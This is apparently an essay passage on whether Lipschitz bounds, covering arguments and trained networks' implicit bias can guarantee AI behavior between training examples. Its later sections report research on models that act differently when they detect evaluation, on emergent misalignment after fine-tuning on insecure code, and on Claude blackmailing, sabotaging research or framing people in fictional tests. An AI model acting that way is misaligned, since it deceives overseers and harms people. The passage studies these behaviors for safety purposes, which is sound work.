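Fast tests exist for Lipschitz limits, but passing one shows only that a function is close to satisfying the limit. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) considers a function on a grid with n coordinates and k values per coordinate. The tester can look up the function's value at any grid point. It picks random pairs of points that differ in a single coordinate and checks whether their values differ by more than the limit allows.

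The test always accepts a function that respects the limit. If more than a fraction ε of the function's values would have to change for it to respect the limit, the test rejects it with probability above two-thirds, and repeating the test raises that probability. The number of queries grows as n·log(k)/ε. Earlier tests needed a number of queries proportional to n² and worked only for scores that were multiples of a fixed step.

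With ten coordinates that each take 100 values and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 6,600 queries, times a constant, which is far fewer than the grid's 10^20 points. But a function that passes may still violate the limit at up to 1 percent of the grid points, or 10^18 points. The test also weights all grid points equally, while real requests are concentrated in a small part of the grid.

The test would almost certainly miss the earlier exception, where the right score is +1 at one combination of 30 yes-or-no features and −1 at all the others. If the limit is a change of 1 per feature, only 30 of the roughly 16 billion neighboring pairs violate it, namely those that include the exception. By the 3/n rule, the trainers would have to check about 1.6 billion random pairs to find one with 95 percent confidence. Labeling all 1.07 billion combinations would be less work.

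The test works well when violations are common. If more than 1 percent of the scores would have to change to meet the limit, roughly 1 in 3,000 neighboring pairs breaks it, so about 9,000 random neighboring pairs are enough to find a violation. A developer could reasonably use the test to discard a bad assumption early.

### Estimating reach from samples

For guarantees based on the shape of the decision boundary, the developer needs a lower limit on its reach, which is small wherever the boundary bends sharply or encloses a thin gap. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, proposed an estimate for samples that lie exactly on a smooth shape, with the direction of the shape known at each one. For every pair of sample points x and y, the method computes

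|y − x|² / (2h),

where h is the distance from y to the flat line or plane that touches the shape at x. This is the radius of the ball that touches the shape at x and passes through y. The estimate is the smallest such radius.

Suppose a forbidden corridor with straight, parallel walls is 0.1 wide, so the reach is at most 0.05. Two sample points directly opposite each other give an estimate of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If the closest sampled pair is offset by 0.1 along the corridor, the estimate is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, twice the true value. The estimate can never be too low, and it can only fall as the sample grows. An overestimate is dangerous because it leads the developer to space the examples too far apart.

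To limit the error, the developer has to know more about the shape, such as a limit on how quickly its curvature can change. Aamari and colleagues proved that without this limit, no estimator's worst-case error shrinks to zero, however large the sample. Even with it, the error can shrink slowly. *Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (2020) gives a lower bound on the error that shrinks as n^(−(k − 2)/d), where n is the number of samples, d is the dimension of the shape, and k is the number of derivatives with known limits. A boundary in a ten-dimensional space has d = 9, so with k = 3, halving the error can take 512 times as many samples.

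In *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning*, Aamari, Berenfeld and Levrard (2022) came close to the best possible rate for estimating reach by estimating sharp bends and thin gaps separately. Their guarantee assumes a minimum reach, limits on the derivatives, and upper and lower limits on how densely the samples fall. A developer who already knows a minimum reach can use it directly to set the spacing, so using this guarantee to justify a cover is nearly circular. They also prove that the μ-reach, which allows for boundaries with corners, can't be estimated reliably for any μ below 1, even for smooth shapes that meet all these conditions, because tiny changes to a shape can change its μ-reach by a fixed amount.

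A related test checks whether realistic inputs lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) describes such a test. The user specifies the surface's dimension, its maximum volume, its minimum reach and the permitted mean squared distance between the data and the surface. The test then reports either that some surface fits the data when these limits are loosened by up to a constant factor, or that no surface fits when they are tightened by up to a constant factor. The factors depend on the dimension, and for borderline data both statements can be true.

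The number of samples does not depend on the number of coordinates, but for d = 2, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula still gives about 200 billion, ignoring an unspecified constant. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of samples, so the result is theoretical. The test measures an average distance, so a rare group of inputs far from the surface would hardly affect it.

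### Rules that turn on one detail

Since statistics can't establish that a target rule is smooth, trainers have to rely on what they know about the rule. For many requests, the right answer clearly depends on small details. In the 57 cases in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, changing one word reverses the right answer, so if distance is measured in changed words, a training example guarantees nothing about any other request.

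Measuring distance as the share of words changed does not help. In a 2,000-word document, changing one word is a distance of 0.0005. If that change should flip the behavior, and the right score has a margin of 0.5 both before and after it, then L is at least 2,000 and the guaranteed radius is at most half a word.

These cases can't show how common such changes are, because researchers collected them on purpose. A developer could estimate this by drawing random prompts, replacing one random word in each, and asking graders whether the right answer has changed. If it never changes in 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such replacements change it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million ways to replace one word in a 20-word prompt, so up to about 1,000 replacements per prompt, on average, could still change the right answer.

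Abrupt changes at legal thresholds are easier to handle. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so the right decision flips between $10,000 and $10,000.01. If the rule is scored as −1 for no and +1 for yes, its slope there is at least 200 per dollar. The same rule can be represented by a smooth score, the amount minus $10,000, which has a slope of 1. Trainers could look up the threshold, but even if they knew only that there was a single one between $9,000 and $11,000, they could locate it to the cent with 18 labels by halving the gap each time.

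Exceptions that override a rule are harder. In the United States, it is a crime to split up cash deposits to keep the bank from reporting them. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant to schedule deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. The assistant should help if the shop takes in $9,000 a day, but refuse if the shopkeeper already has $18,000 in hand and wants to avoid the report. The deposits are identical in both cases, so any distance based only on amounts and dates is zero, and no finite Lipschitz constant allows two different answers at the same point.

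Adding the customer's purpose as another coordinate solves this case, but only for trainers who already know that purpose matters. Many other judgments change gradually. For instance, a request for help with chemistry usually becomes more dangerous as it asks for more specific instructions. A single constant for the whole situation space therefore describes most norms poorly, because it has to be large enough for the most abrupt exception, which makes the required spacing impractically fine everywhere else.

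### Choosing a better distance

Counting words is a crude way to compare requests, and a better measure of distance could make the target rule smooth. In the extreme case, the developer could define the distance between two situations as the difference between their right scores. Every rule would then have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But to compute that distance for a new situation, the developer would need to know its right score, and so wouldn't need training examples.

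A more realistic option is an encoder that places morally similar cases close together and morally different ones far apart. It would put the question about the python process near other programming questions and far from questions about killing pets. It could also separate the shopkeeper's two requests by purpose. If such an encoder worked for every request, a moderate Lipschitz constant could be enough, and the examples might need to cover far fewer dimensions.

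The developer would still have to check the encoder. As with the slope, labels can show that the encoder is unsuitable but can't prove that it is suitable. A single pair of requests that are close together but deserve opposite answers rules the encoder out at that distance. Even if the two requests in every checked pair deserve the same answer, there could still be a bad pair elsewhere. Checking random pairs gives only an average guarantee, which is not enough against an attacker, who needs just one dangerous request that the encoder places among harmless ones.

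A good encoder is still useful. Developers can train it on far more text than they could label and use it for many different rules, so mistakes they find in one task can help them improve others. But for a uniform guarantee, they have to assume that the encoder separates every dangerous request from the harmless ones, including dangerous requests that nobody has thought of yet.

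## Checking the smoothness of the trained network

A trained network is a list of numbers that completely determines its scores, so a computer can in principle calculate its Lipschitz constant from them, accounting for any steep spot between the examples. The right answers can't be checked this way because nobody can write them down for every situation. In practice, the fast methods give a limit far above the network's true constant, and the exact ones work only for small networks. An overestimate is safe but increases the number of examples needed. If the limit is ten times too high, a ten-dimensional cover needs 10 billion times as many.

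### Multiplying the layers

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases and applies an activation function such as ReLU. A matrix's *spectral norm* is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. Other activation functions multiply this limit by factors of their own. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists these as 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU.

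*Power iteration* estimates a spectral norm with little computation. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a strict guarantee requires adding a small margin to it.

The product is often much too high, because it assumes that the steepest direction of each layer leads into the steepest direction of the next. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with two layers and a single input x:

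y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Each layer has a constant of 1,000, so the product is one million. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive. This means z is always zero, so the true constant is 0.

The product can also differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 changes no output, but it can raise the product up to a hundredfold. Kuang and colleagues cite experiments in which the product was too high by factors from about 100 to more than 10^20.

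### Semidefinite and local bounds

Tighter methods use the fact that a ReLU unit's slope is always between 0 and 1. For the function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the product of the layer norms is about 5.1. Letting the two slopes vary independently between 0 and 1 gives a limit of 3, reached when the first unit is on and the second is off. The true constant is 1, because both units switch on together at x = 0.

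LipSDP, a method from 2019, applies this reasoning to all the units at once by solving a *semidefinite program*, an optimization problem over matrices. Solving this program becomes very slow for deep networks. A newer method, ECLipsE, solves one small program per layer instead. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's running time grows only in proportion to the depth, and its memory use does not grow with depth.

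Kuang and colleagues tried ECLipsE on a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits. The product gave a bound of 26.78, which ECLipsE lowered to 17.88 in just under five minutes. For a ten-dimensional cover, that reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 57. Searching for the best rescaling of the units, without a semidefinite program, lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

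Semidefinite bounds can still be loose, because they have to hold for every choice of biases. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Changing the bias from π to 0 gives 2 sin(x), which has a constant of 2. A method that does not use the biases must therefore give a bound of at least 2 for both sums.

A developer can get much tighter bounds by considering only inputs near one point. In a small ball around that point, many units stay on or stay off for every input, which fixes their slopes. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested this on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product of the layer norms was 3 × 10^10, while the slope at the center of the ball was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball, their bound fell until it nearly matched that slope.

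A local bound is valid only inside its ball, so if the ball around an example has radius ρ, the guaranteed radius is the smaller of ρ and γ/L, where L is now the local constant. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, Xu and Sivaranjani's local bounds gave guaranteed radii on average 6.1 times as large as those from the product. If every radius grew by that factor, a ten-dimensional cover would need about 76 million times fewer examples.

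The largest networks in their tests had 70 layers of 120 units, or about a million weights, and each method had a one-hour limit. The original LipSDP could not finish in that time on networks with 30 or more layers unless it split them into pieces. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 8,000 times as many weights as the largest of these networks, and it contains attention layers, which these programs do not cover.

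### Exact answers for small networks

A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the on-off patterns that some input produces. With 100 units there are 2^100 conceivable patterns, or about 10^30. Luo and colleagues describe LipMIP, which uses integer programming to find the exact constant over a bounded region and can rule out many patterns at once. It works only for small networks.

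A fast method that computes the constant for every network is unlikely to exist, because the problem is *NP-hard*. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems for which computer scientists believe none exist. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, no fast method can even approximate the constant reliably. These results concern the worst case, so the constant may be much easier to compute for a particular network.

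A developer can find out whether a cover works without knowing the constant, by checking whether the decision flips anywhere within δ of each example. *Branch-and-bound* verifiers do this directly. The verifier first computes the range of values each unit can take inside the ball, and from these ranges a lower limit on the margin. If the limit is above zero, the decision cannot flip. Otherwise, the verifier picks a unit that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately, which narrows the ranges in each. It continues until it has proved every case or found an input that flips the decision. Thirty undecided units can produce up to 2^30 cases, about a billion.

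Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, estimate that the computation needed for formal verification grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons and layers. Verifiers usually use loose bounds to reduce computation, and even then they work only on small to medium-sized networks. A cover also requires running the verifier separately for every example. At one minute each, a million examples would take one machine almost two years, although many machines could share the work.

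### Building the limit into the network

A developer can also build a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs, instead of measuring a finished network. If every layer's spectral norm is at most 1, so is their product, and no further calculation is needed. Massena and colleagues used such networks on ImageNet photographs, for which they consider verifiers too slow.

Only the ratio of the margins to the constant matters, so a constant of 1 is no achievement by itself. Training can improve this ratio considerably. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared two small networks that each classified 45 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The bound was 15.2 for the network with capped weights and about 7,619 for the one trained in the usual way. Fooling the capped network took larger changes to the photographs.

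Smoothness can require a much larger network, however. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a developer has n examples with d coordinates each, and the labels are partly random, as they are when graders disagree. If a network with p adjustable weights fits these labels more closely than their true averages would, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

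√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Merely fitting the labels takes about n weights, but fitting them with a constant near 1 takes about nd. For 100,000 examples with 1,000 coordinates, that is 100,000 weights compared with 100 million. A network with a million weights could fit the labels, but its constant would be at least about 10.

When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every random input. Any one function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a tiny chance, about e^(−nd/L²), of matching the random part of n labels. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of the smooth ones is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L².

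The law has several conditions:

- The examples are independent draws, and their labels contain real randomness that the network has fitted.
- The inputs are spread so that smooth functions really are nearly constant over them. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for a bell curve in many dimensions, and for mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
- The weights have a limited size, and the network's output changes at a limited rate as they change. Otherwise a few enormous or extremely precise weights could encode all the labels.

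Text doesn't obviously meet the second condition. The law also gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so a network with enough weights can still be steep. A developer can avoid the law by not fitting the random part of the labels, but the network will then disagree with some labels. Around those examples, a small Lipschitz constant only guarantees that the network's outputs for nearby inputs will disagree with those labels too.

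### Why transformers are harder

*Self-attention*, the central step of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. In the standard version, the weight one token gives another grows exponentially with the dot product of their vectors, after the model has multiplied those vectors by learned matrices.

The problem appears even when each vector is a single number and every weight matrix is just 1. With three tokens whose values are s, 0 and −s, the middle token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If its value rises slightly above 0, it gives more weight to s and less to −s, and its output rises (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as its value. This slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The formula doesn't limit s, so the slope can be arbitrarily large.

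A bound does exist if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not much of a restriction in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But the bound can still be very large. For inputs within a radius R, n tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, a formula that Luo and colleagues quote becomes

√3 · √(R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

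For 1,000 tokens, that is about 122 when R is 1 and about 11,000 when R is 10. If each of 32 layers contributes the smaller factor, their product is nearly 10^67.

Two other standard parts add to the difficulty. *Layer normalization* divides each vector by the spread of its coordinates, which keeps later inputs bounded but is extremely steep when the coordinates are almost equal. It turns both (0.001, −0.001) and (1, −1) into (1, −1), so swapping the two tiny coordinates changes the output 1,000 times as much as the input. (In practice, a small number added to the spread limits this slope.) *Residual connections* add each block's input to its output, so a block with a constant of 1 can double the network's overall constant, and 50 such blocks can multiply it by 2^50, about 10^15.

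Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average and scaled down the dot products in attention. They also capped the weights after every training step so they could choose the bound in advance. Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Upper limit on the Lipschitz constant | Next tokens predicted correctly |
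|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weights capped at 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Weights capped at 16, four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |

Smaller tasks were easier. A model with 2 million parameters reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Its prediction loss was lower than a larger public baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

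10^264 is an upper limit, and the true constant is probably far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, so its layers don't come close to the worst case the calculation allows for. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods to future work. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) still describes guarantees for transformers as challenging, and notes that much of the work on certified robustness has dealt with images.

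### Putting the transformer bound into the spacing formula

Suppose a model refuses when it scores a token that opens a refusal higher than one that opens an answer, and the difference γ at a training example is 5. If the bound applied directly to this difference, the guaranteed radius γ/L would be 5/10 = 0.5 for the first model in the table and 5 × 10^(−264) for the third.

The first figure is too large because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square over all the coordinates, and a change in the output could be confined to the scores of the two tokens being compared. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the difference between those scores can change up to √(2 × 50,000) ≈ 316 times as fast as the bound implies. This reduces the radius for the first model to about 0.0016.

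Which prompts lie within such a radius depends on how far apart tokens are. Newhouse and colleagues cap the root mean square of each token's embedding at 1. Two unrelated tokens with embeddings at the cap are typically about 1.4 apart, and no two tokens can be more than 2 apart. A radius of 0.0016 therefore contains another prompt only if two tokens have almost identical embeddings. A radius of 5 × 10^(−264) is too small for the usual 32-bit number format to represent, so the ball around each example contains only the example itself. The guarantee then covers only the prompts in the training set, which the developer could check by running the network on them.

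A smaller constant would not necessarily help, because the distance between two prompts is the largest difference at any one position. Replacing every token can therefore count as no more than replacing one. Any radius large enough to cover every replacement of a single token also covers every other prompt of the same length, and the model would have to treat them all alike. The distance is better suited to swapping words for synonyms with close embeddings. Inserting a word near the beginning shifts all the later tokens and can put two nearly identical prompts far apart.

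Bounds in embedding space are also stricter than necessary, because they cover the points between tokens, which no typed prompt can reach. For very small changes to a text, a developer can instead try every possibility. A 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in one token, which is feasible to run, but about 475 billion that differ in two.

Another option is *edit distance*, the fewest characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. LipsLev, a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues, trains convolutional text classifiers, which are simpler than transformers, to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in this distance. If such a classifier has a large enough margin, changing a few letters cannot flip its decision. This protects against deliberate misspellings, but if the guarantee covers two edits, changing "legal" to "illegal" cannot flip the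 decision either.

### Checks that use only queries

Users and outside auditors often can't see a model's weights, so they can only send it prompts and study the replies. The steepest slope they find is only a lower limit on the network's constant, as with the target rule.

Random testing can bound how often a model fails if the tests resemble real use. That condition does not hold if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case. It assumes that the evaluator sees the model's behavior in only finitely many situations, that some possible models react to cues of being evaluated, and that at least two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Any given set of test results is then equally likely from either of these two models,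 so no analysis of the results can distinguish them.

The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The same problem arises without cues whenever nothing limits how fast behavior can change. Cues make it worse because the differences in behavior no longer have to be rare. A model could misbehave in half of all real situations and in none of the tests, and more tests with the same cue would never reveal it.

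Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated robots that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One robot always takes the safe path, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated runs of each kind, their failure rates were as follows.

| Robot | Tests | Real use |
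|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe path | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. The model printed the correct label for every new request. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcement, the model printed the intended label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make a model switch its behavior when it is told it is being evaluated, but not how often such a switch arises by accident. It also suggests that testers can disrupt a crude switch by varying how their tests look.

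A second result shows how closely tests must resemble real use. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely, and let I be the information, in natural units (nats), that the model's observations give about whether it is in a test. The probability of any kind of response can then differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). If the model can distinguish the two with 55 percent accuracy, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. A model that never gives dangerous instructions in tests could therefore still give them in one of ten real conversations. Keeping the difference below 1 in 10,000 requires an accuracy of at most about 50.005 percent.

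Behavioral tests can find failures and measure how a model behaves under the tested conditions, and Santos-Grueiro does not dismiss them. But ruling out a hidden switch takes evidence from inside the model. One example is a sufficiently low Lipschitz bound computed from the weights, which would hold whether or not the cue was present and would prevent a small cue from flipping a decision. Networks can also contain deviations that no efficient query test detects.

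## What trained networks do between their examples

The bounds on the number of examples are so large partly because they allow for functions that training may never produce, such as one that matches every example but has a narrow bump between them. Developers use *gradient descent* rather than picking at random among the networks that fit. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If this nearly always leads to a simple function, and the target rule is simple too, then a guarantee doesn't need to cover every function that fits the data. There is good evidence that training tends to produce simple functions, but it is much less clear whether the simple function is the one the trainers want.

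### Smooth curves from wide networks

The most precise result concerns networks with one input and a single, very wide layer of ReLU units. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved that gradient descent on such a network approaches the curve through the examples that adds the least bending to the network's starting function. They measure bending by squaring the second derivative and adding up the result over the range of the examples, with a weighting that depends on how the developer draws the network's random starting weights.

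If the starting function is zero and the starting weights come from a suitable uniform distribution, the result is the *natural cubic spline*, roughly the shape of a thin strip of wood held at the examples. The bound on the largest gap between the network and the spline shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ReLU units, so quadrupling n halves the bound.

In the five-example case, the correct scores lie on a straight line, and the spline is that line because it has no bend. The line plus 1,000 times the polynomial would fit the examples equally well, but gradient descent would not produce it. Five examples are enough for such a network if the target is the straight line.

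The smoothest curve through two correct examples can still give a wrong decision between them. Suppose the scores at the five examples were −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 1.95 and 1.95. The spline's steep climb between 0.5 and 0.7 causes ripples on both sides. At 0.2 its score is about 0.017, so the system refuses a request halfway between two that it answers.

The theorem assumes that training minimizes the squared error, uses all the examples at every small step, and starts after a suitable straight line has been subtracted from the scores. Jin and Montúfar proved a similar result for networks with several inputs. Both results apply to networks so wide that training barely changes the individual weights, which poorly describes how language models learn.

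### Slow waves before fast ones

Experiments with other networks also show a bias toward smooth functions. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained to fit a mixture of ten frequencies learned the low ones first, even when the highest was ten times as strong as the lowest. Small changes to the weights damaged the high frequencies most, which suggests that a network needs finely tuned weights to produce them.

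For very wide networks, theorists can explain this by splitting the error into patterns that shrink independently, each at its own rate λ. After training time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of a pattern's error remains, and slow waves usually have a larger λ. At t = 5, less than 1 percent of the error remains for a pattern with λ = 1, compared with 95 percent for one with λ = 0.01. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview of the subject, notes that this theory explains the bias only in certain situations.

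The bias toward learning slow waves first matters most when aliasing makes a slow wave and a fast one agree at every training example. Once a network has learned the slow wave, it has no training error left, so longer training won't move it toward the fast one, even if the fast one is the target.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that raised accuracy on new images tended to produce networks that were smoother near the examples but had higher frequencies overall. The margin argument depends on smoothness near the examples, but these measurements describe typical behavior and don't limit the steepest slope.

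### When the simplest rule is wrong

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on every combination of yes-or-no features outside a chosen set, then examined their scores inside it. Many scoring functions fit the training combinations, and the networks tended to learn the one with the lowest degree, which puts as little weight as possible on terms that multiply many features. Abbe and colleagues proved this for three simple kinds of model, under conditions such as a very large number of features or very small starting weights, and observed it in small transformers with 15 features. This tendency belongs to the network and holds whatever the target is, unlike the earlier assumption that the target itself has low degree.

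Suppose a plant has a main cooling pump and a backup, and exactly one should run, because running both overloads the power supply and running neither lets the plant overheat. An assistant should refuse any request that would leave both pumps on or both off. Let x be +1 if the main pump is on and −1 if it is off, and let y be the same for the backup. The correct refusal score is x·y, which has degree 2. If the training data never include a request to turn both pumps off, x + y − 1 fits the data just as well and has degree 1.

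| Main pump | Backup pump | Right score | Lowest-degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | +1 (refuse) | +1 (refuse) |
| On | Off | −1 (allow) | −1 (allow) |
| Off | On | −1 (allow) | −1 (allow) |
| Off | Off (not in training) | +1 (refuse) | −3 (allow) |

Abbe and colleagues tested this same function with 13 irrelevant features added, and their transformer learned something very close to x + y − 1. An assistant that learned x + y − 1 would let someone turn off both pumps, and its margin would be three times as large as on any training example, so a large margin doesn't show that the decision is right. The missing situation differs from two of the training examples in only one feature. One more example would correct the mistake, but only if someone thought to include it.

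Abbe and colleagues also consider a majority vote among three people, in which the first two never both vote no in the training data. When those two vote no and the third votes yes, the lowest-degree score wrongly gives yes as the result.

The errors can be very large. Suppose the correct score is the product of 15 features, so it is always +1 or −1, and the training data include only combinations with at most six features at −1. A theorem in the same paper implies that the lowest-degree score then has an average squared error above 9 million. Abbe and colleagues use this result to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

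The preference varies with the type of network. It was weaker in some ordinary multilayer networks, and high learning rates can weaken it further. Abbe and colleagues also tested transformers in which each position can use only earlier positions, as in most language models. The transformers had to learn the product of two features out of 16, and one of those two stayed at +1 throughout training. Without explicit information about position, the average learned score had the right sign on the unseen cases for only one of eight placements of the two features, and only narrowly, and adding position information made the sign wrong for all eight.

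### Narrow training with broad effects

Simplicity is harder to define for a language model, but experiments can show how far the effects of a few thousand examples spread. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained an undisclosed security flaw.

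The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it was only 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

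In a control experiment, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The model did not become similarly misaligned. The responses were the same in both datasets, so the difference came from the stated purpose. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent behind the examples as well as their content.

Similarity to the training examples still affected how often the models gave misaligned answers. The rate rose when the questions asked for answers in the form of Python code, even in models that had shown no misalignment on the original questions. A test that used only ordinary questions would have missed the problem in those models.

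Later studies have found the effect in other models and with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and thirteen datasets and warns that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

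One explanation is that "give harmful answers" is a smaller change to the model than "write insecure code but behave well otherwise". The persona study supports this with evidence that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data share a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

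Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data about as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. This resembles the result for wide networks, where the final curve depends on the starting function, although that theorem doesn't cover language models.

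The effect may be less robust than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found that it depends strongly on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but that rapid recovery largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Developers therefore can't yet predict from a dataset how far its effects will spread.

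### Demonstrations, reasons and stories

Training can also spread good behavior. In "Teaching Claude Why", Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets to try to stop it from misbehaving in fictional tests. They measured how often it pursued a goal in these tests by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
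|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude resists and explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

How well the training examples worked depended on more than their closeness to the test situations. The plain demonstrations showed the right decision in situations much like the tests, yet removed only a third of the misbehavior. The advice examples were far less similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. They worked as well as the largest set of demonstrations with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

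An example's effect depends on the quality of its response as well as its location in the situation space. Claude rewrote each response in the advice examples to fit its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training by trial and error. In another experiment, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should not have affected the decision, but changing it moved the model away from the character it had learned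 in safety training.

Anthropic has since developed *model spec midtraining*, a method based on the idea that demonstrations alone don't determine which lesson is intended. It trains a model on documents that explain the desired principles and the reasons for them before training it on demonstrations.

Training on situations that resemble a test can also make the test misleading. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such situations, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations resembling the test. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own.

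### Close variants of easy questions

A more direct way to check behavior between examples is to ask a model several versions of the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, order or layout change, but the task and its difficulty stay the same. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer every prompt in a family correctly four times out of four.

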